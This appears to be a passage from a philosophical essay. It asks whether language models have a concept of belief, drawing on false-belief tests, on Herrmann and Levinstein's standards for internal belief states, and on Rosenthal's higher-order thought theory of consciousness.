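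As the ledger shows, Fodor is right that sorting isn't enough. But inferences about perception, desire and action can still be the best evidence that a model has the concept of belief, even if the concept doesn't consist in them. It is hard to see how a model could draw these inferences reliably in unfamiliar situations if it represented only what people had last seen.

### One concept without one set of cells

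In the surgical patients, a decoder for other people's beliefs performed at chance on the patients' own beliefs. Yet people apply the same concept of belief to themselves and to others. The thought that you and Tom believe different things about the jar wouldn't make sense if "believe" meant one thing for Tom and another for you.

If researchers found that the states a model uses to represent Tom's beliefs don't work for its own, a critic might naturally conclude that the model has no general concept of belief, only a trick for dealing with characters in stories. The same reasoning would imply that the patients have no general concept of belief either.

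The critic could answer that the patients' brains may have a shared signal outside the one stretch of cortex that was recorded. This is quite possible, but the model may also have one in another layer or along another direction.

A system may not use a shared signal for its own beliefs and other people's. Suppose the program with the richer ledger stores Tom's beliefs as words and its own as map coordinates, and has a rule for converting one into the other. A decoder trained on the words would fail on the coordinates, but the program could still detect that its beliefs differ from Tom's. Its general concept of belief, if it has one, depends on the conversion and on what the program does with the result. The concept could similarly depend on connections between separate groups of cells in the brain, or between separate states in a model.

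If the concept of belief needn't be located in any one set of units, finding a set that responds to other people's false beliefs is only modest evidence that a system has the concept. It would be more useful to test whether the system connects other people's beliefs with its own. Suppose you and Tom both saw the jar go on the table and have heard nothing since. If you now learn that Tom is wrong about where it is, you should conclude that you were wrong too. A system that handled Tom's beliefs and its own completely separately couldn't draw this conclusion, however good its false-belief units were.

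### Standards for a model's own beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal state of a language model plays the role of a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These standards concern the model's own beliefs, such as a belief that the jar is in the cupboard. They don't directly test whether the model has the concept of belief, because a creature can have beliefs without being able to think about beliefs.

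There is an indirect link, however. "Tom thinks the jar is on the table" is itself something that a model might believe. If it really did, it would need the concept of belief, since nobody can believe something that they can't think. One can therefore extend the standards to the model's beliefs about Tom:

| Standard | Applied to beliefs about the jar | Extended to beliefs about what Tom thinks |
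|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | In the false-belief story, "Tom thinks it is on the table" comes out as true |
| Coherence | "It is in the cupboard" and "It isn't in the cupboard" don't both come out as true | "Tom thinks it is on the table" fits with "It is in the cupboard", but not with "Tom has no idea where it is" |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for jars, cities and numbers | It also works for statements about what people think |
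| Use | Changing the state changes the model's answers as a change of belief would | Changing the state changes where the model expects Tom to look |

Each standard is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein show that accuracy or coherence alone isn't enough. Burns and colleagues had searched hidden states for coherent patterns in order to find beliefs. But many properties other than truth are about as coherent, including being what most Westerners believe. A decoder meant to find what a model takes to be true could therefore find what the model represents other people as believing. Researchers can also make the reverse mistake and take a model's own beliefs for ones it ascribes to others.

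There is some weak evidence that models don't satisfy uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between negated and unnegated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical requirement, because states that vary too much between topics would be hard to find and interpret. The human cells didn't satisfy a similar requirement of uniformity between other people's beliefs and one's own, so a lack of uniformity is a poor reason to deny that a model has the concept of belief.

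The standard of use is the most relevant one because it connects belief with action. Herrmann and Levinstein give the hypothetical example of a model advising someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model that was using that state as a belief should stop recommending the umbrella and might suggest a newspaper instead. The equivalent test for Tom would push "Tom thinks the jar is on the table" towards false and check whether the model stops predicting that he will go to the table. Steele and colleagues changed only which colour their models reported, and they take no position on whether the states they found satisfy these standards.

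### Thoughts about one's own mental states

The concept of belief also matters to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory of consciousness, which holds that a mental state is conscious when you have a thought that you are in it. You might believe that the jar is in the cupboard, and reach for the cupboard door, without the belief being conscious. The belief becomes conscious when you also think that you have it, without seeming to have inferred this from anything. That thought requires some concept of belief, just as the thought that the jar is made of glass requires some concept of glass. The theory therefore implies that a system with no concepts of mental states has no conscious mental states.

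A well-known objection to the higher-order thought theory of consciousness is that babies and many animals seem to feel pain consciously but probably lack sophisticated concepts such as belief. Even three-year-olds usually fail false-belief tests. If higher-order thoughts require such concepts, the theory implies that babies have no conscious pain, and most people would rather reject the theory than accept that.

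Rosenthal replies that the concepts can be minimal. A baby in pain needs some way of thinking of the state it is in, but doesn't have to understand what pain is or that others can feel it. It also doesn't need the concept of belief, since the thought is about pain.

The reply makes the theory more believable, but a concept can be too minimal to support higher-order thought. A laptop that warns of a low battery has a state about one of its own states, and nobody calls that a higher-order thought. Defenders could say that a thought must combine with other thoughts, as Evans required, but then they have to show that a baby's thoughts combine in this way.

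If a thin concept is enough, false-belief tests are weak evidence about whether someone has higher-order thoughts. A child who fails them may still have such thoughts, because the tests require a richer concept than the theory does. Passing them doesn't show that a model has any either, since a system could understand other people's beliefs perfectly without ever having a thought about its own. The thought that Tom believes the jar is on the table, for example, is about Tom's mental state, so on Rosenthal's theory it makes none of the thinker's own states conscious.

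Even the experiments about oneself don't test what the theory requires. The surgical patients imagined a future mistake, and the models in Ackerman's game had to infer what a player called "you" knew. Higher-order thoughts are about one's current state, and they don't seem to come from inference. To find them in a language model, researchers would have to identify internal states that represent its other current states, and show that these representations come from those states and not from text about the model.
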